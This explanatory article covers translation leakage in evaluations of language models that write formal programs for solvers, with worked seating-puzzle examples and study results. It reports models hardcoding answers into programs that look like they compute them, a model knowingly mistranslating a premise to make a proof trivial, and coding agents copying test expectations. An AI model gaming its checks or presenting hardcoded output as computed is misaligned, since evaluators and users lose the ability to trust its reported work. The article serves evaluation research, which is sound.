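# Translation leakage and lost answers in evaluations of language models that write formal code

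## How a language model answers a question through formal code

A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally answers a question by reasoning in ordinary language and then stating the answer. This is called direct answering. The model can instead translate the question into a formal program (Python code, a list of constraints, a planning file, or a set of logical axioms with a statement to prove). Outside software then runs the program to find the answer. A model used this way is called a formalizer. The outside software is called a solver, whether it is a plain Python interpreter, a constraint solver, a planner or a proof checker.

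Combining a language model with a solver is appealing because the model can read messy English, which solvers handle poorly, and the solver can do long calculations, where models make mistakes. But the combination makes test scores harder to interpret. A right answer may come from the solver's search, or the model may have already solved the problem before writing any code. An answer marked wrong may also have been right at an earlier step and then lost before scoring.

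### One puzzle, five steps

Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, counted from the left. Ann is left of Bob. Cy is not in chair 1, and Bob is not in chair 2. Who sits where? *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses this puzzle without the clue about Bob and chair 2. With that clue, only one seating fits.

The puzzle is quick to solve by hand. Bob cannot be in chair 1, because Ann is somewhere to his left, and a clue rules out chair 2, so Bob is in chair 3. Cy cannot be in chair 1 either, so Cy is in chair 2 and Ann is in chair 1.

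A formalizer takes a longer route to the same place:

1. **Question.** The builders of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) write the question or generate it with software.
2. **Formal program.** The formalizer translates the question into code. Many formalizers are now reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working, the reasoning trace, before they write the program.
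3. **Solver output.** A script cuts the program out of the model's reply and passes it to the solver, which runs it and returns something like "Ann = 1, Bob = 3, Cy = 2".
4. **Reported answer.** The raw output has to become an answer in the form the question asked for, say "Ann, Cy, Bob". Sometimes the program prints that form itself. Otherwise a fixed rule or a second call to a language model does the conversion.
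5. **Scored answer.** Scoring software looks for the final answer in the output (answer extraction) and marks it right or wrong, either against a reference answer or by testing it against the clues.

The language model controls the second step, and language models are often used in other steps too. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to clean up program outputs because the programs might not print the requested format. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a Fudan University and Tencent benchmark of Chinese logic problems, language-model agents rewrote the questions to make them harder, and another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether each answer matched the reference. Only the solver's run is reliably free of language models, and the solver runs whatever program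 it is given.

### Declarative and imperative programs

Formal programs come in two styles, which differ in who does the searching. A declarative program states what a solution is and lets a solver find one. Here is the seating puzzle for Z3, a widely used constraint solver that programmers call from Python:

```
from z3 import *
Ann, Bob, Cy = Ints("Ann Bob Cy")
s = Solver()
for p in (Ann, Bob, Cy):
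    s.add(p >= 1, p <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(Ann, Bob, Cy))
s.add(Ann < Bob, Cy != 1, Bob != 2)
s.check()
print(s.model())
```

These lines list the unknowns, the chairs each person may take and the clues. Z3 finds the seating from them without being told how to search. Similarly, planning files describe the possible actions and the goal, and a planner finds the sequence of moves.

An imperative program states how to search. In plain Python:

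```
from itertools import permutations
for Ann, Bob, Cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if Ann < Bob and Cy != 1 and Bob != 2:
        print(Ann, Bob, Cy)
```

This version checks all six seatings and prints any that fit the clues. The clues are unchanged, but the model now also chooses the search method, and it may choose a bad one. Suppose the program instead seats Cy, then Bob, then Ann, each in the lowest-numbered chair still open to them, and never changes a choice. Cy takes chair 2 and Bob takes chair 1, so Ann has no chair to the left of Bob. The program reports that the puzzle has no solution, even though it states every clue correctly.

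*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides question answering into parsing (turning the text into a formal description), planning (deciding which steps lead to the answer) and execution (carrying out those steps). A model that answers directly does all three. When the model writes an imperative program, it parses and plans, and the interpreter only executes. When it writes a declarative program, the model only parses.

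### Where the approach came from

Davis (2023), in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, traces programs that solve word problems to Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT system of 1964. Systems in which a language model writes the program took shape in late 2022. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (program-aided language models), had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, write Python instead of a worked answer. When asked how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes lines that set the starting money to 23, multiply the number of bagels by the price, and subtract the result. The Python interpreter, rather than the model, does the arithmetic.

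Having Codex write a program for an interpreter to run raised its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 65.6% to 72.0%. The lower score came from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step in words before it answers. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, chain-of-thought fell to 23.1%, while the programs still got 61.2%. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the model's written reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so its trouble was mostly with arithmetic, which the interpreter does when the model writes a program. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reported an average gain of around 12% over chain-of-thought from the same idea on math and finance questions.

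Logic puzzles don't set the order of their own steps the way bagel problems mostly do, and in 2023 researchers turned to declarative programs and solvers. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a language model writes the problem in symbolic form, a solver reasons over it, and an interpreter (a set of rules or another language model) puts the result back into words. If the symbolic form would not run, the system used chain-of-thought instead. On puzzles about the order of objects in a row, which resemble the seating puzzle, GPT-4 scored 75.25% with chain-of-thought and 87.63% with the system. But on PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic deduction questions that suit step-by-step reasoning, it scored 98.79% with chain-of-thought and 83.20% through the solver. Ye and colleagues compared declarative and imperative programs directly on word problems that call for systems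 of equations, and Codex scored 69.4% with declarative programs and 43.4% with imperative ones.

The model was supposed to handle the language while the solver did the search, with guarantees that a model's own reasoning lacks. Those early results came from models that were weak reasoners by later standards, and the comparison has since become much less one-sided. In *Reality Check*, Amonkar and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on scheduling, trip-planning and logic-grid problems. Formalizing did worse than direct answering in 15 of 24 pairings of model and dataset. In *HyperLogic*, however, code and solvers helped with problems too large to work through in text. No model scored above 16% on its hardest questions when answering directly, and access to a sandbox where the model could write code and call solvers added 17 to 40 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 rose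 from 15.6% to 55.7%.

Davis raised an objection to this scheme that still applies. If the model writes all of its code before any of it runs, and leaves the numerical work to the run, the code must handle every value the numbers could take, including difficult ones that the question does not contain. Davis's example is whether an oddly shaped object fits through a round hole. The answer is obvious if the object is tiny or huge, but a program for the general case must also handle tight fits. A model can avoid this by looking at the numbers, settling the easy case itself and writing code to match, but then it is doing more than translating.

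### What the solver guarantees

Let F be the facts in the question and F\* the formulas that the model writes. The solver guarantees that any answer it returns follows from F\*, but not that the answer follows from F, because it has no access to F. Ye and colleagues state this limit when they write that their method guarantees the answer "with respect to the parsed specification". Pan and colleagues similarly write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

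The output is correct for the program, but it is correct for the question only if the translation is faithful, meaning that the program states everything the question states and adds nothing that settles the answer. An imperative program offers an even weaker guarantee, because the interpreter ensures only that the instructions are followed, and the search they carry out may itself be faulty.

Omitting or mistranslating a single clue in the seating puzzle can produce a wrong answer. If the model leaves out the clue about Cy, two seatings satisfy the program: the correct one, and another with Cy in chair 1, Ann in chair 2 and Bob in chair 3. Z3 returns one of them, and may well return the correct one by luck. A solver can also check whether a second solution exists, and Ye and colleagues have their system abstain when it finds one. If the model instead writes "Cy != 2" where it should have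 written "Cy != 1", the only solution is the wrong seating, with Cy in chair 1. The solver returns it without reporting an error or ambiguity, because it satisfies every formula and no other seating does.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes formal programs that do not run from those that run but encode the wrong problem. When a program does not run, the system can send the error message back to the model for another try, but a program that encodes the wrong problem produces no such message. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that a solver working from an unfaithful translation may "make the answer look more rigorous without making it more correct".

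Faithfulness can also be hard to judge, because a translation that follows the question word for word can still drop something the question relies on. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example in which a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. Given a word-for-word translation, the solver returns "uncertain", because the formulas don't include the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. Human readers supply both facts without noticing.

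### Why evaluations score only the last step

Amonkar and colleagues, in their 2026 study of solver-like behavior, observe that evaluators judge formalizers almost only by whether the program's output is correct. This measure is practical because scoring the output is easy and automatic, and the same scorer works for direct answering, so evaluators can compare the two methods in one table.

Scoring the program itself is much harder. A question can have many faithful translations that look very different, so a program that doesn't match the reference may still be correct, and the reference itself may be wrong. *HyperLogic* cites an audit of FOLIO, a well-known set of logic problems written by experts, that found 42.5% of FOLIO's formalizations incorrect. To get trustworthy answers to its own questions, *HyperLogic* used two models from different companies to translate each question independently.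 A human expert then reviewed both translations, because two translators can misread a question the same way and agree on the wrong answer.

The reasoning trace is even harder to check. The companies behind closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini release at most a summary of it. Where the full text is available, it is very long. In the 2026 study, the traces of DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 26,572 tokens (words or pieces of words). A simple script cannot identify whether the model is designing the program or solving the problem in a given passage, so Amonkar and colleagues had to use another language model to label the passages and then check a sample of the labels by hand.

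If an evaluation checks only the output, a one-line program that prints "Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3" gets the same score as one that searches all six seatings. The one-line program is an extreme case of translation leakage, in which the translation step puts all or part of the answer into the formal program, so the solver does not have to find it. The opposite fault is a lost answer, in which the model or the solver had the right answer, or would have had it from a faithful translation, but the score does not reflect it.

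## What counts as translation leakage

A program leaks if some value in its output comes from the formalizer's own solving rather than from the solver's search under the question's constraints. Ordinary translation also takes some reasoning. For example, the formalizer has to determine that "Ann is left of Bob" means `Ann < Bob`, and that one number per person is enough to describe a seating. This reasoning isn't leakage, because it leaves the whole question for the solver.

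This defines leakage by dependence, meaning where a value came from. Searching the code for the answer would be simpler, but it would flag some legitimate programs and miss some that compute nothing. A legitimate program for the seating puzzle contains the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which are also the numbers in the answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) reports 1,843 hardcoded constants, which a detector can find, but also 792 methods that never read the problem and used a fixed arithmetic routine to turn its index number into a plausible answer. Those answers are fabricated rather than leaked, because there was no solved answer to leak. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which studies AI agents that reproduce social-science results, includes an audit based on dependence, in which a language model looked for statistics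 in the output that had "no computation path from the dataset".

### Four grades of program

In their 2026 study of solver-like behavior, Amonkar and colleagues graded programs by how much of the trace answer they inherit. The trace answer is the one the model states in its reasoning trace, before any program has run. The grades are hardcoded, partly fixed, steered and independent. Here is a program of each grade for the seating puzzle. All of them start with the same lines, which define a check that a seating obeys the three clues:

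```
from itertools import permutations

def fits(Ann, Bob, Cy):
    return Ann < Bob and Cy != 1 and Bob != 2
```

A hardcoded program prints an answer it does not compute:

```
print("Ann", 1, "Bob", 3, "Cy", 2)
```

The program still contains the check but never calls it. A reader who skims the code sees the clues and may assume that the program uses them. In one case, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had to plan a day of meetings in San Francisco. It worked out in its trace that the traveler should leave Nob Hill at 10:58, reach the Presidio at 11:15 and meet Robert until 1:15. Its program was a list of sentences giving that itinerary and a command to print them.

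A partly fixed program computes the answer, but the formalizer has written some of its own decisions into the code. Suppose the model has deduced in its trace that Bob must be in chair 3:

```
Bob = 3
for Ann, Cy in permutations([1, 2]):
    if fits(Ann, Bob, Cy):
        print("Ann", Ann, "Bob", Bob, "Cy", Cy)
```

The solver now has two seatings to try instead of six. On another meeting problem, GPT-OSS-120B wrote a program that added up travel and meeting times, but only for the one route the model had already chosen.

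Translation leakage can also happen when a model tries to make a program faster. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on writing solver programs. Prompting for search shortcuts made some programs faster and others slower or less correct. The risk was concentrated where the model had replaced the solver's own machinery with "unverified bounds, hard fixes, or algorithmic substitutions". A bound that the model works out for one particular problem partly fixes a decision, and if the bound is wrong, the solver never searches where the answer is.

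A steered program searches all the alternatives, but the formalizer has arranged the search so that it returns the trace answer:

```
for Ann, Cy, Bob in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if fits(Ann, Bob, Cy):
        print("Ann", Ann, "Bob", Bob, "Cy", Cy)
        break
```

An independent program searches under all the stated constraints, whatever the trace concluded:

```
for Ann, Bob, Cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
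    if fits(Ann, Bob, Cy):
        print("Ann", Ann, "Bob", Bob, "Cy", Cy)
        break
```

The steered and independent programs differ only in the order of the names after `for`. Python tries the order 1, 2, 3 first, so the steered program first tries Ann in chair 1, Cy in chair 2 and Bob in chair 3, which is the trace answer. With all three clues, both programs find the same seating because only one fits. Without the clue about Bob, two seatings fit, and the steered program prints the one with Cy in the middle while the independent program prints the one with Bob in the middle.

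Under the dependence definition, steering is leakage only when the question leaves a choice open. In the study, a language model assigned the grades, and a human reviewer overturned one "steered" label on the same grounds. The shortest plan was unique, so the order of actions in the program could not have changed the result.

Steering is also the hardest grade to recognize, because the evidence is in the trace, not the code. Amonkar and colleagues told their grading model to use the label only if the trace shows that the formalizer made a choice in order to reproduce its answer, and not as a reasonable default such as taking the earliest free slot. In one example, Qwen3.8-27B predicted in its trace which itinerary was probably the expected answer, worked out that preferring the earliest departure and the earliest meeting would produce it, and wrote that preference into the search. The same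 code would have counted as independent if the trace had not included this reasoning. Companies with closed models release at most a summary of the trace, so nobody outside the company can reliably make this distinction for those models.

### The changed-value test

To test for dependence, an evaluator can change one value in the finished program that the question states, leave the rest of the program the same, and run it again. If the program finds its answer from the clues, it should give the right answer to the changed question.

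Changing "Bob is not in chair 2" to "Bob is not in chair 3" in the seating puzzle means editing `Bob != 2` to `Bob != 3`. Bob still cannot be in chair 1, since Ann is to his left, so he must be in chair 2. Ann is then in chair 1 and Cy is in chair 3.

| Program | Output for the original puzzle | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2 | Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2 (wrong) |
| Partly fixed, with `Bob = 3` | Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2 | nothing |
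| Steered | Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2 | Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3 |
| Independent | Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2 | Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3 |

The hardcoded program still prints the old answer, which the edited clue forbids. The partly fixed program finds that no seating with Bob in chair 3 passes the check, and prints nothing. The steered program passes, because it does search and the edit has ruled out the seating it tries first.

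Some partly fixed programs pass too. Suppose the formalizer had instead written `Ann = 1` and left the program to search over Bob and Cy. Ann sits in chair 1 in both versions of the puzzle, since neither Bob nor Cy can, so the edit doesn't expose the fixed value. Changing only "Cy is not in chair 1" to "Cy is not in chair 2" in the original puzzle does expose it, because the right answer becomes Ann 2, Bob 3, Cy 1 and the program prints nothing. An evaluator therefore needs to change several clues, one at a time, and will still miss steering.

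The test also has to keep the program fixed. Benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic, which regenerates the GSM8K word problems with new values, give the model the changed question and check whether accuracy drops. That is a sensible test of the model, but it would not detect leakage, because a formalizer that hardcodes its answers could solve the new puzzle in a new trace and hardcode the new answer.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method turns the equations in a model's written answer into a small program, changes one number, runs the program and compares the result with the model's own answer to the changed question. In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. LLaMA-2-7B-chat began by multiplying 16 by 3 and gave her daily earnings as $82 instead of $18. When the price is changed to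 $5, the program taken from that answer gives $205 instead of $45. The program is wrong at both prices, so the change in its output shows only that it uses the price and doesn't return a hardcoded answer.

Not every question allows such an edit, either. Hegde found a valid change for 937 of 1,319 test questions, or 71%.

### Faults that resemble leakage

Training-data contamination means that the test questions or their answers were in the text the model was trained on. It concerns where an answer came from, whereas leakage concerns what the program does with it. Both occur when, for example, a model has memorized a published puzzle's solution and writes a program that prints it. Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, describe "No Logic" programs, which return a result without any steps to reach it, and attribute them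 to memorized information. Someone reading only the code could not tell whether the model had memorized the result or worked it out.

Memorization and translation leakage need different remedies, though. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested for memorization on BlocksWorld, a decades-old planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, by replacing the names of its objects and actions with nonsense words. Direct answering did far worse on the renamed puzzles, while formalizers held up as long as the researchers added no extra constraints. Renaming makes a remembered answer harder to use, but it doesn't prevent leakage, because a model can still solve a seating puzzle about Xib, Vor and Plen in its trace and then write code that only prints the answer.

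Code that hardcodes the expected results of software tests looks even more similar to leakage. *TestJack* (2026), on auditing coding benchmarks, lists as warning signs constants that match the tests' expected values and `if` statements keyed to the exact inputs that the tests use. It also recommends changing such an input slightly, which is the same as the changed-value test. But a coding agent that games its tests can copy the expected values from the test files, so passing doesn't show whether it could do the task. A formalizer normally has no answer key, so if it prints the right seating, the model did solve the puzzle, and the mistake would be to credit the solver. Hiding the tests therefore helps against copying but not against leakage.

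An honest mistranslation is a program that encodes the question incorrectly but searches correctly. For example, the earlier program with `Cy != 2` in place of `Cy != 1` prints the wrong seating. After the edit to Bob's clue, it prints Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3, which happens to be right. Both outputs follow from the clues as written in the program, so neither is leakage.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a mistranslation that helps. Amonkar and colleagues treat added, dropped or altered constraints as formalization errors, not as inherited answers. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied translations into the language of the proof checker Lean. They define "formalization gaming" as unfaithful translation that lets a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed. They treat a mistranslation that blocks the proof as only a limit of the model's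 ability. Their definition depends on the outcome and requires no claim about the model's intent.

Leakage as defined here doesn't require intent, but the formalizer must do some solving. A formalizer leaks if it works out the consequences of a misreading and adopts the misreading because of them, but not if it misreads a clue and happens to get an easier puzzle.

### Hard cases

Some restrictions in a program come directly from the question. In one of Amonkar and colleagues' examples, the question asks for a half-hour meeting on a Monday and mentions that Frank does not want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a program that only allows meetings ending by 9:30. Amonkar and colleagues classify the program as independent because reading a preference as a firm limit is interpretation, even if imperfect. The case is less clear because the model had already found the slot from 9:00 to 9:30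 in its trace, and mentioned that result just before deciding to enforce the limit "to be safe".

We can settle this by checking whether the output changes under the other reading. If Frank's meeting only had to start by 9:30, it could in principle run until 10:00. But another participant, Melissa, is busy from 9:30 to 10:00, so 9:00 is still the only start time that works. The output therefore doesn't depend on which reading the model chose.

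That program also illustrates the most common source of confusion, a trace that solves the puzzle followed by a program that solves it again. The program tries each possible start time against everyone's calendar, and would do so whatever the trace had concluded. The model's earlier effort was wasted, but it did not leak. It is tempting to count any match between the trace answer and the output as leakage, and that would be a mistake, since two correct methods ought to agree. Even a shared error proves little. Amonkar and colleagues examined 84 independent programs whose trace answer was wrong, and 37 of them printed the same wrong answer. A model that misreads a clue will carry the misreading into its reasoning and its code alike. (Their grading model may also have missed some subtler inheritance, as they acknowledge.)

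Numerical conditions are harder because the formal language may have no way to state them. PDDL, the standard language for planning files, cannot express some of the numerical rules that Huang and colleagues added to BlocksWorld. If a rule requires the blocks numbered in multiples of 3 to form one tower in ascending order, the formalizer has to work out which blocks those are and write the finished tower into the goal. Amonkar and colleagues call this partly fixed even when the language leaves no alternative. Another rule might require exactly five stacks. If the formalizer then allows only the blocks that the question's goal places on the table to be put there, Amonkar and colleagues call the program independent, because the restriction comes from reading the goal.

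The ruling on the tower seems right, if a little harsh. The planner did not work out the tower, so it should get no credit for that part of the answer. But the model made no mistake, and Amonkar and colleagues say that fixing decisions in this way can be harmless or even necessary. The ruling also makes leakage depend partly on the language. In Python, the same rule takes a line or two of arithmetic, and the formalizer can leave the numbers to the interpreter.

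Unstated commonsense facts are the hardest case. People often leave out premises that a solver can't proceed without. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) treats these facts as axioms that everyday inference needs, and counts a system as accurate only if it supplies them. In the earlier example of Harry and *Walden*, a faithful translation adds that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

Other additions come much closer to the answer. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, use the example of arguing that you should take an umbrella because the forecast is for rain. If *r* stands for the forecast and *u* for taking the umbrella, *u* does not follow from *r* alone, but it does follow from *r* together with the rule *r* → *u* (if the forecast is for rain, you should take an umbrella). Adding the rule is different from adding *u* itself,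 which would leave nothing to prove, but when *r* is the only other premise, the rule is nearly the whole answer.

A model can also be asked for rules that lead to a different conclusion. For each premise and claim, Feng and Hunter had DeepSeek-V3.2 write one chain of statements leading to the claim and another leading to something neutral or contradictory. If the formalizer picks the chain after deciding what the conclusion should be, the solver's verdict repeats the formalizer's decision. A workable test is whether the formalizer would have added the fact regardless of the answer. "Harry is a person" passes easily, but a rule about umbrellas may fail if the model wrote it after settling on a conclusion about umbrellas.

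Kim and colleagues describe a problem whose premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and whose conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that whoever won the most medals in the place where a Games was held won the most at that Games. Supplying that rule would be fair, since it is general and the proof still has to apply it. GPT-5 instead added the conclusion itself as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise so that it was identical to the conclusion, after noting in its trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Both programs leak, but DeepSeek-R1's has no added axiom and would look like a mere mistranslation to anyone who had not read the trace. Kim and colleagues consider added world knowledge more ambiguous than an added conclusion, and probably no definition could remove all of that ambiguity.

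### Whether leakage matters when the answer is right

If Ann, Cy and Bob only want a valid seating, they don't need to know how the program found it, because they can check it against three clues in a few seconds. The same goes for many scheduling and planning problems, where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Huang and colleagues score plans by running them through a validator, which is good enough for a user who has one. They concede that a correct plan can come from code that misdescribes the problem, but they found no cases in the 20 samples they checked and knew of no feasible alternative to scoring the plan.

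Amonkar and colleagues took the opposite view in *Reality Check*. They argued that a practitioner has "no way of interpreting and verifying" a program with a hardcoded answer, whether or not the answer is correct. This is fair about the program, which contains nothing to verify, but it goes too far as a claim about the answer, because the practitioner can still check the seating against the clues.

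Their worry is more compelling when the answer itself is hard to check. Anyone can confirm that the seating obeys the clues, but confirming that no other seating does means trying the rest. In the meeting problems, where the traveler wants to see as many friends as possible, it is easy to check that an itinerary is feasible but much harder to check that no itinerary fits in one more friend. The benchmark's scorer can compare the answer against a reference solution, which a real traveler would not have. Some of the BlocksWorld tasks have no solution. A planner that searches every possibility and finds no plan has proved this, but if a program merely prints that no plan exists, the user has to trust the model. In all of these cases, the reason to use a solver was its search, which a hardcoded program skips.

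Leakage also matters for easily checked answers when someone makes a claim about what produced them. A researcher who compares direct answering with formalizing wants to know what the solver adds. It adds nothing when the program is hardcoded, so each correct answer from such a program is a direct answer wrongly counted as a success for formalizing. Al-Khalili and colleagues make a related argument for judging programs by more than their output, and compare it to being right for the right reason. But they take the right reason to be a recognizable mathematical rule, so they mark down brute-force programs that try every possible value. For a claim about solvers, brute force is acceptable. The six-seating search, for example, is very crude, but it takes nothing from the trace.

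A user who relies on the solver's guarantee without checking is safe only while the model's own reasoning is right. In the 2026 study by Amonkar and colleagues, none of the 19 hardcoded programs gave a correct output when the trace answer was wrong, compared with 32% of the 84 independent ones. When the trace answer was right, all 26 hardcoded programs passed, so users could not have told from a record of passes whether a program was hardcoded or independent.

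## How often models solve the problem before writing the program

Reasoning models usually solve the problem in their traces before they write the program, but most of the programs then solve it again from scratch. Translation leakage is much rarer. The best evidence on both points comes from *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, the November 2026 study that is the source of the four grades of program. Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 traces and the programs that followed them.

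### Labeling 2,000 traces

The researchers drew 100 problems from each of four datasets. Calendar Scheduling asks for a meeting time that fits everyone's calendar. Meeting Planning is the San Francisco task from the earlier examples. ZebraLogic contains logic-grid puzzles about who lives in which house. BlocksWorld is the block-stacking puzzle, here with extra constraints. The models wrote programs in plain Python and in a declarative language, which was PDDL for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the other datasets.

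Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 800 programs each, one per problem in each language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote only 400, in one language per dataset, because the model behind its API changed during the study. When the researchers reran 20 old prompts, the new traces were four to five times shorter. The Python and Z3 prompts asked for a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose", so a model that solved the problem in its trace was going against a mild instruction.

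A passage counts as solving if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. In the seating puzzle, "Bob can't be in chair 1, so he must be in chair 3" would count. Restating the clues, choosing how to represent them in code or working out what an ambiguous clue means would not count.

Gemma 4 31B, which was not one of the three models under test, labeled the traces. It read each trace in segments of at most 2,000 tokens and marked each paragraph as solving the problem or not. (In a pilot with 6,000-token segments, 83% of its replies got stuck in a loop.) It then read the solving passages together and extracted the trace answer, if they contained one. Finally, it compared the trace with the program and graded the program as hardcoded, partly fixed, steered or independent. Ordinary scripts checked whether the trace answer was correct and whether it matched the program's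 output.

One of the researchers labeled 110 paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels, and 103 of the labels (94%) matched. Gemma's judgments of whether trace answers were complete matched the reference labels in 39 of 40 cases. The evidence for the program grades is a little weaker. Gemma's grades matched a second language model's on 19 of 20 programs and a human's on 38 of 40. However, the human could see Gemma's reasons for each grade, which makes agreement more likely.

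### Most traces already contain an answer

By these labels, 85% of the traces contained some solving, and solving took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 71% of the traces, solving took up at least a tenth of the length, so stray remarks don't explain the 85%. In 77% of all traces, the solving passages stated a complete answer to the problem the program was supposed to solve. An earlier hand-labeled sample of 160 traces, in *Reality Check*, had also suggested that solving was common.

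| Model | Average trace, in tokens | Tokens spent on solving | Complete trace answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26,572 | 6,123 | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15,310 | 3,788 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,892 | 575 | 13% |

GPT-OSS-120B wrote by far the shortest traces but spent the largest share of them on solving, about 30%. The error rates in the last column may be a little too high, because Gemma sometimes merged two tentative Meeting Planning itineraries into one answer that the model never gave. DeepSeek's figures come from a different mix of languages, so the rows are not a strict ranking.

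Models did more solving as problems got bigger on Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic, but not on Calendar Scheduling or BlocksWorld. On Meeting Planning, solving rose from 3,873 tokens per trace in the smallest third of problems to 10,971 in the largest third, while the programs' accuracy fell from 70% to 51%. On ZebraLogic, solving rose from 532 to 4,148 tokens and accuracy fell from 90% to 78%, though GPT-OSS-120B did not follow this pattern. Doing more solving on larger problems is roughly the opposite of what the approach is meant to achieve, since handing the search to a solver should save the most work on those problems.

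Most of this effort was redundant. When a trace contained solving, the program still computed the answer independently in 89% of cases for DeepSeek and 77% for each of the other two models. The remaining programs either reused something from the trace or produced no output. When the trace contained a complete answer and the program computed its own, the two answers matched exactly in 1,027 of the 1,174 cases where they could be compared.

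### Few programs inherit the answer

Of the 2,000 programs, 1,791 ran and printed something. Amonkar and colleagues found that 163 of these (9%) inherited all or part of the trace answer, with 47 hardcoded, 88 partly fixed and 28 steered.

GPT-OSS-120B wrote all 47 hardcoded programs, and DeepSeek and Qwen wrote none. Forty of the 47 were for Meeting Planning in Python, and the other seven were for BlocksWorld, also in Python. Of the programs that ran, 43% were hardcoded when GPT-OSS-120B did Meeting Planning in Python (40 of 93), compared with 0.4% in the rest of the study (7 of 1,698). The overall rate of 2.6% is therefore a poor guide to any particular system.

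The other two grades were more spread out. Partly fixed programs appeared mostly on BlocksWorld, Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic. Most of the steered programs were for Meeting Planning in Python. These programs searched over possible orders for visiting friends, but tried the order from the trace answer first.

The count of 163 could be too high or too low. A human checked Gemma's labels on 20 programs and overturned two of the ten inheritance labels, so Gemma may have counted some programs that inherited nothing. The human agreed with all ten "independent" labels, but ten is a small sample of the 1,628 programs with that label. If Gemma had missed inheritance in one of every 20 of them, the true total would be about 240, and a sample of ten would still probably contain no misses.

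The 9% also covers only programs that ran, which excludes most of Qwen's Z3 programs for Meeting Planning. All the data come from three models on constraint problems, with one attempt per problem in each language. Rates for theorem proving or for closed models could be quite different.

### What happens when the trace answer is wrong

Amonkar and colleagues split all four grades of program by whether the trace answer was correct. This comparison includes the gap between hardcoded and independent programs after a wrong trace answer. It covers only programs with a complete trace answer that the scripts could check.

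| Grade of program | Correct when the trace answer was wrong | Correct when the trace answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 0 of 19 | 26 of 26 |
| Partly fixed | 1 of 13 | at least 93% |
| Steered | 2 of 2 | at least 93% |
| Independent | 27 of 84 (32%) | at least 93% |

The zero in the top row is nearly true by definition, since a program that prints a wrong answer will be wrong. The 32% is more informative because it means that a real search found the right answer in about a third of the cases where the model's reasoning had failed to find it. A hardcoded program has no such second chance, and a partly fixed one almost never does. Both steered programs found the right answer, which makes sense because they could still search past the wrong one, but two cases are too few to establish that steering is harmless.

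The grades in the right-hand column are almost indistinguishable. But GPT-OSS-120B also hardcoded answers when it had solved the problem incorrectly, and 19 of the 45 hardcoded programs in the table printed a wrong answer.

The hardcoded and independent programs come from different models and datasets, so the 32% does not show what share of GPT-OSS-120B's hardcoded failures a proper program would have fixed. Qwen, for example, wrote Python programs for BlocksWorld after 29 wrong trace answers, and none of those programs was hardcoded. A fair estimate would need independent programs from GPT-OSS-120B for the problems it hardcoded.

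An independent program also gives the model only a limited second chance. Of the 84 independent programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the trace and another 20 printed a different wrong answer. Two unrelated errors could match by chance on a calendar problem with few open slots, but they rarely would on an itinerary or a full logic grid, where there are many more ways to go wrong.

A shared misreading seems the most likely explanation. In *Reality Check*, Amonkar and colleagues reviewed 80 examples by hand to find out why programs from Qwen3 and GPT-5 gave wrong answers or found no plan. Most of the errors, including 95% of Qwen3's, were wrongly stated constraints. For example, one program treated a start time as an end time.

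The changed-value test could often distinguish a misreading from inheritance that Gemma overlooked. A program that has only misread one clue will still respond to a change in another, while a program with a decision fixed in its code may not.

If misreading is the main cause of the 37 shared errors, a match between the trace answer and an independent program's output is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both rest on the same reading of the question. The match is still some evidence that the answer is right, since those errors make up only about 4% of the 1,027 cases in which the two agreed.

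### Solving and accuracy

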